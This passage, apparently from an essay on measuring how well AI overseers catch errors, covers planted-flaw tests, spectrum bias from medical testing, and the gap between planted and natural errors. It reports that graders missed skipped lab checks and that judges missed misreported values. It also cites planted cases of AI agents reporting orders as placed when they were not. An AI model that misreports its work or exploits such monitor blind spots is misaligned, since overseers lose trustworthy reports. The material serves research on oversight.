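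Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, guard against this by adding a constant to the spread. They wanted to estimate how well a model answers a large set of questions while checking only a few answers. A weaker model answered every question ten times, and they grouped the questions by how much its answers varied. Each group's share of the checks was then proportional to

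N × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75),

where N is the number of questions in the group and p is the weaker model's average agreement with itself. Since the spread is never more than 0.5, a question in the least predictable group is at most 1.67 times as likely to be checked as one in the most predictable group. Liu and colleagues also prove that the weighted estimate is right on average for any division that checks at least one question in every group. A bad guess therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

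Across their tests, the method needed 22.9% fewer checks on average than random sampling for the same precision. They also tried weighting every question individually by the weaker model's uncertainty, which did no better than random sampling. Sometimes the weaker model was confident about a question that was hard for the stronger one, and the few such questions in the sample received very large weights. Weighting by cell avoids this problem. For planted flaws, the reference panel could serve as the weaker model.

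The experimenter could also plant flaws in stages and revise the division as results come in. *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes one method. Before each new check, the program draws a plausible value for the spread in every group, given the results so far, and chooses the next group as if those values were true. Groups with few results have a wide range of plausible values, so the program keeps checking them until more results narrow that range.

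### Clear-cut patients

The mix of cases can make a medical test look better than it is, a problem called spectrum bias. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein examined why many tests had looked promising at first but later proved worthless. One reason was that researchers had tried the tests on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. Their examples included carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance in the blood that doctors had hoped would reveal cancer.

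*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why a test can look more accurate in one group of people than in another. Many diseases are a matter of degree, and a test makes most of its mistakes on people near the dividing line. The paper gives the example of a pregnancy test, which would look more accurate at an antenatal clinic than among the general public. The women at the clinic are mostly well into pregnancy or are friends and relatives who aren't pregnant, while the public includes women in the first days of pregnancy.

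They also work through an invented example of a test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from its orthopaedic clinic. The test detects 97% of the infections and wrongly flags 3% of the uninfected people. In a study of the general population, the same test detects 72% of infections and wrongly flags 8% of uninfected people. If 10% of a doctor's patients have the infection, a positive result is right 78% of the time according to the hospital figures, but only 50% according to the population figures.

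Researchers compared 218 real evaluations of diagnostic tests using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in a sick person divided by the odds in a healthy one. The ratio was three times as high in studies that recruited sick and healthy people separately as in studies of ordinary patients, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 4.5. For a test with a false alarm rate of 10%, a bias of this size would make a true detection rate of 80% look like 92%. The bias can be much larger. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, the measured accuracy of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms of a rupture than in other studies.

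A test that contains only obvious flaws has the same problem. With obvious flaws in their real proportions, the overseer in the earlier example would catch 96% of them, compared with 81% of all flaws. Clean controls can also be too clear-cut. If every control is an exemplary report, the false alarm rate will be lower than on ordinary reports, which often contain odd but correct statements.

An experimenter can estimate the size of the effect by recalculating the results without the borderline cases. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* does this for antibody tests by dropping the 241 blood samples with intermediate readings and keeping 615 clear ones. The researchers fixed the cut-offs in advance and ran the analysis once, so they couldn't pick the most striking result.

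Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the name "spectrum effect" because a test really performs differently in different groups. They advise evaluating a test on the people it is meant for. That advice is harder to follow with overseers, because a doctor can usually find out later who was ill, but nobody may ever find out which reports contained errors.

### Why the natural mix is hard to learn

One way to learn the natural mix is to have experts search real work for errors. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) lists the usual objections: natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable, laborious to label and different from one model to the next. For example, in *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts checked 1,161 reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference against the papers themselves and found 20 false statements in the reviews.

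Twenty errors are enough to show that such statements are rare, but too few to show how subtle or severe the errors tend to be. If two of the 20 were both subtle and severe, the 95% confidence interval for the share of errors that are both would run from about 1% to 32%. Experts also miss subtle errors, so even a careful search will undercount them.

Using errors that someone has already found takes less work, but these are mostly the easy ones. For example, if the hospital keeps a list of everything the overseer from the four-cell example caught in a year of checking reports, that list leaves out the errors the overseer missed.

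| Cell | Real errors | On the list | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious, minor | 500 | 475 | 59% |
| Obvious, severe | 200 | 196 | 24% |
| Subtle, minor | 200 | 100 | 12% |
| Subtle, severe | 100 | 40 | 5% |

Subtle severe errors are 10% of the real errors but only 5% of the list. An experimenter who used the list as the target mix would estimate that the overseer catches 87% of errors, when it catches 81%. The estimate is too high because the list leaves out the flaws the overseer missed. CriticGPT's detected bugs came from a list of this kind, so the critics' scores on detected bugs and on inserted bugs are for two different mixes.

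*Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* describes the same problem in medicine. Researchers often evaluate these tests on patients who come to a clinic with symptoms. These patients tend to carry more bacteria, which makes their infections easier to detect. The detection rate can fall substantially when health workers screen whole communities.

Planted flaws can partly correct the list. If a test shows that the overseer catches 40% of subtle severe flaws, 40 such flaws on the list represent about 100 real ones (40 ÷ 0.4). This works only if the overseer catches planted and natural flaws of that kind equally often. It also can't estimate the number of flaws of a kind the overseer never catches, like Litvak's seven deletions, because zero divided by zero is undefined.

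Asking a model to imitate natural errors doesn't produce the natural mix either. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compares bugs written by a language model with bugs from real students. Annotators mistook 84% of the model's programs for human work and rated its errors as more plausible than the real ones. But 68% of the model's bugs were faulty conditions or faulty boundaries. The students' mistakes were more varied, and 28% of them didn't fit any named category.

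### When natural errors are harder within a cell

Weighting corrects for having too many flaws in one cell and too few in another, but it can't correct for planted flaws in a cell being easier or harder than the natural errors they represent.

*DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a very large difference of this kind. Gemini 3 Pro wrote long descriptions of 1,000 images, and human annotators marked and corrected the errors. Another model then planted new errors in the corrected descriptions. A third model tried to find the planted errors from the text alone, and Wang and colleagues threw out the ones it found. The models under test had to mark every wrong word. They were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model marks most of the wrong words and few of the right ones.

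| Model | Natural errors | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The planted errors were much easier to find than the natural ones, even after the screening. The different kinds of error in the two sets don't explain the gap, because GPT-5.4 marked 70% of the wrong words in planted errors about colour and only 7% in natural errors about colour. Reweighting the planted errors by type would therefore still have greatly overestimated its score on natural errors. A more likely explanation is that the natural errors involve details a leading model had already failed to see, while the planted ones replaced correct descriptions that other models could check against the image.

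The models' ranking changed less between natural and planted errors than their scores did. Across the 15 configurations in the published results, the rank correlation between the two sets is about 0.87. But Claude Opus 4.6 tied with GPT-5.4 on natural errors and did far worse than it on planted ones, so planted errors can mislead even about which of two overseers is better.

Other experiments have found smaller gaps. *HalluGen* (2025) describes a program that looks for invented detail in digitally restored images. The program gave a faulty image a higher suspicion score than a sound one 91% of the time when the planted detail contradicted the original measurement, and 77% of the time when the detail was consistent with it. On the real output of restoration programs the figure was 73%, so the harder planted flaws predicted the program's performance on real flaws fairly well.

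*Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests AI reviewers on contradictions that a language model had planted in papers. People rated 34% of a sample of 50 as not following coherently from the neighbouring sentences. The researchers argue that awkward wording should make the contradictions easier to spot, which makes the reviewers' poor results more worrying. That is reasonable if planted errors are easier to find than natural ones, as they were in the image descriptions. But GPT-5 did worse on injected faults in data pipelines than on real ones, so the experimenter can't assume that planted errors are easier, or that they are harder.

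The best check is to test the same overseers on some natural errors as well. *OptArgus* (2026) does this for AI systems that turn business problems into mathematical models. The researchers planted errors in some correct models, and also had 13 AI systems write their own models for the same 484 problems. Experts checked the resulting 6,292 natural attempts for errors. Few experimenters have the resources to label so many, but even a small natural set could reveal a gap as large as the one in the image descriptions.

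### Eight kinds of error in patient records

Ghafouri's clinical experiment shows how much an overall detection rate can depend on the mix. Its AI agents retrieved test results from simulated patient records and placed orders for drugs, tests and referrals. She made 416 copies of 193 runs that had no known errors and planted one error in each copy. She gave the copies to the benchmark's own grader, which compares an agent's work with reference answers and rules, to a separate program that checks whether the agent followed the required steps, and to the six AI judges. The table gives the percentage of each kind of error they caught.

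| Planted error | Number | Grader | Step checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Order that ignores a lab result | 60 | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| Required lab check skipped | 38 | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100 | 70 | 35 |
| Missing order reported as placed | 60 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
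| Wrong clinical code | 60 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All errors | 416 | 91 | 71 | 87 |

The grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped lab check and caught every other error. Its overall score of 91%, the highest, is therefore the share of errors that are not skipped checks. If skipped checks were half of all errors, the grader would score 50%.

An overseer that flags every run rejected by either the step checker or a majority of the judges catches 97% of the errors, without needing reference answers. It caught every error of seven kinds, so the misses must all be misreported values. It therefore catches about 80% of misreported values, and if they made up half of all errors, it would catch about 90% overall.

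The severity results also depend on the mix. The judges caught more of the most severe errors than of the others, but nine of the 12 most severe errors were tenfold overdoses, which most judges find easy to catch. The results therefore can't show whether the judges recognized that these errors were dangerous or only noticed that the doses were too high. Ghafouri assigned severity by fixed rules, and no clinicians reviewed the grades.

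Individual judges also wrongly flagged between 1% and 14% of the clean runs. The experiment can't provide a false alarm rate for the grader or the checker, because Ghafouri counted a run as clean only if it had passed both. How often a judge's warnings are right also depends on the share of runs that contain any error. If 1% of runs did, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be right, and if 5% did, 63% would be.

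Ghafouri also looked for natural errors among 587 unaltered runs that the grader had accepted. The step checker flagged nine of them, or 1.5%. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but hadn't looked up the lab result it needed to make that decision. The grader therefore has the same blind spot in real runs as in planted ones. Together, the grader and the checker caught every planted error of all eight kinds, so these nine may be nearly all the natural errors of those kinds in the 587 runs. The result doesn't show how common other kinds of error are, since both programs might miss them.

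### Reporting a range of weights

Since the natural mix is uncertain, the experimenter should calculate the result for several plausible mixes. In the four-cell example, suppose the hospital thinks subtle severe flaws make up 5% to 20% of the total and subtle minor flaws make up 10% to 30%. The remaining flaws are obvious, with five minor ones for every two severe ones.

| Mix | Subtle, minor | Subtle, severe | Detection rate in use | Subtle severe flaws' share of missed cost |
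|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly obvious | 10% | 5% | 88% | 70% |
| Best guess | 20% | 10% | 81% | 78% |
| Many subtle flaws | 30% | 20% | 71% | 86% |

The detection rate varies by 17 points across the three mixes, far more than the margin of error from testing 200 flaws. Planting more flaws would not narrow this range, but checking more real reports might. The last column is more useful to the hospital, because subtle severe flaws account for most of the harm from missed flaws under all three mixes. This holds even without an exact figure for how harmful a missed severe flaw is. With the best-guess mix, their share is 57% if a severe flaw does three times as much harm as a minor one, and 88% if it does thirty times as much.

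An experimenter choosing between two overseers can calculate the mix of flaws at which their ranking changes, and then judge whether the real mix could plausibly be on either side of it. The hospital can prefer Skepthical to Claude Code without knowing the exact share of numerical errors, as long as it is confident the share is well under 60%.
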